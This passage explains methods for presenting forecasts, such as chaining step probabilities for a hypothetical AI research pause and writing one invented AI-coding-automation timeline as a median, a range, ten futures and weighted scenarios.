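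A story in which a policy works shows only that it could work. Writers can make almost any plan succeed by inventing helpful events, and a vivid success may seem likelier than it is. Adding probabilities would make the method more useful. Suppose the pause needs four things to happen, with these invented chances, each assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded:

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| The company reports that AI can automate its research | 80% |
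| The government orders a pause | 50% |
| The rival country agrees to pause too | 40% |
| Inspections keep both sides honest | 60% |

The chance that all four happen is about 10%. Making the company's report certain would raise it only to 12%, but doubling the chance of the rival's agreement would raise it to 19%. The writer learns from this that diplomacy matters more here than stricter reporting rules, unless diplomacy is much harder to improve.

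### One forecast written four ways

The invented forecaster from April 2025 has a median of April 2029, while her most likely year is 2027. Suppose her milestone is the Automated Coder, AI that can do all of a leading company's coding. A headline could give her median:

> Forecaster sees even odds that AI will take over coding at a top AI company by spring 2029

This is accurate, and "even odds" shows that she isn't sure. But the same statement would be just as true if she were certain that the date fell within a few months of April 2029. Readers may also remember "by 2029" as "in 2029", though she gives that year only a 12% chance.

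A range shows how uncertain she is:

> She gives an 80% chance that this will happen between September 2026 and mid-2036, and a 10% chance that it will take longer.

The range doesn't show how likely she thinks each year is. A reader might assume that she gives AI a 50% chance of getting there by August 2031, the middle of the range, but her forecast reaches 50% more than two years earlier. The range also makes 2027 look no more likely than 2035.

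The third version divides her distribution into ten equal parts and takes the middle date of each:

> Imagine ten equally likely futures. AI takes over coding in 2026 in one of them, in 2027 in two, in 2028 in two, and in 2029, 2030, 2032, 2034 and 2040 in one each.

Readers can now see that AI takes over coding by the end of 2027 in three of the ten futures, close to her actual figure of 32%. They can also see the cluster of early dates and the long tail. But the rounding makes 2027 and 2028 look equally likely, though she gives them 17% and 15%. It also makes 2032 look special when it only stands for a group of nearby dates, and it hides the 5% chance that AI takes over coding after early 2040. The ten futures also come with no explanation of why they differ.

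A weighted pair of stories can provide reasons:

> There is about a one-in-three chance that AI takes over coding before 2028. In one such scenario, coding agents improve quickly through 2026. Early in 2027, a leading company realises it could manage without its programmers but not without its AI, and its staff spend their days choosing experiments. There is about a two-in-three chance that the takeover takes until 2028 or later. In one such scenario, AI writes most code in 2027, but people still have to fix its larger projects. New data centres take years to get electricity, and the company still needs its programmers until late 2030.

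Each story is set near the middle of its period, so neither describes an extreme case. Together, the two periods cover every possible date. The stories are about equally long and dramatic, which should reduce the risk that one seems more likely just because it is more exciting.

The probabilities apply to the periods, not the plots, and "for example" may be too weak to make that clear. A reader could conclude that this particular company has a one-in-three chance of having this particular realisation in early 2027. The pair also omits most of the forecast's detail within each period. Someone who reads only the second story would not learn that the forecaster gives a one-in-ten chance to dates after mid-2036.
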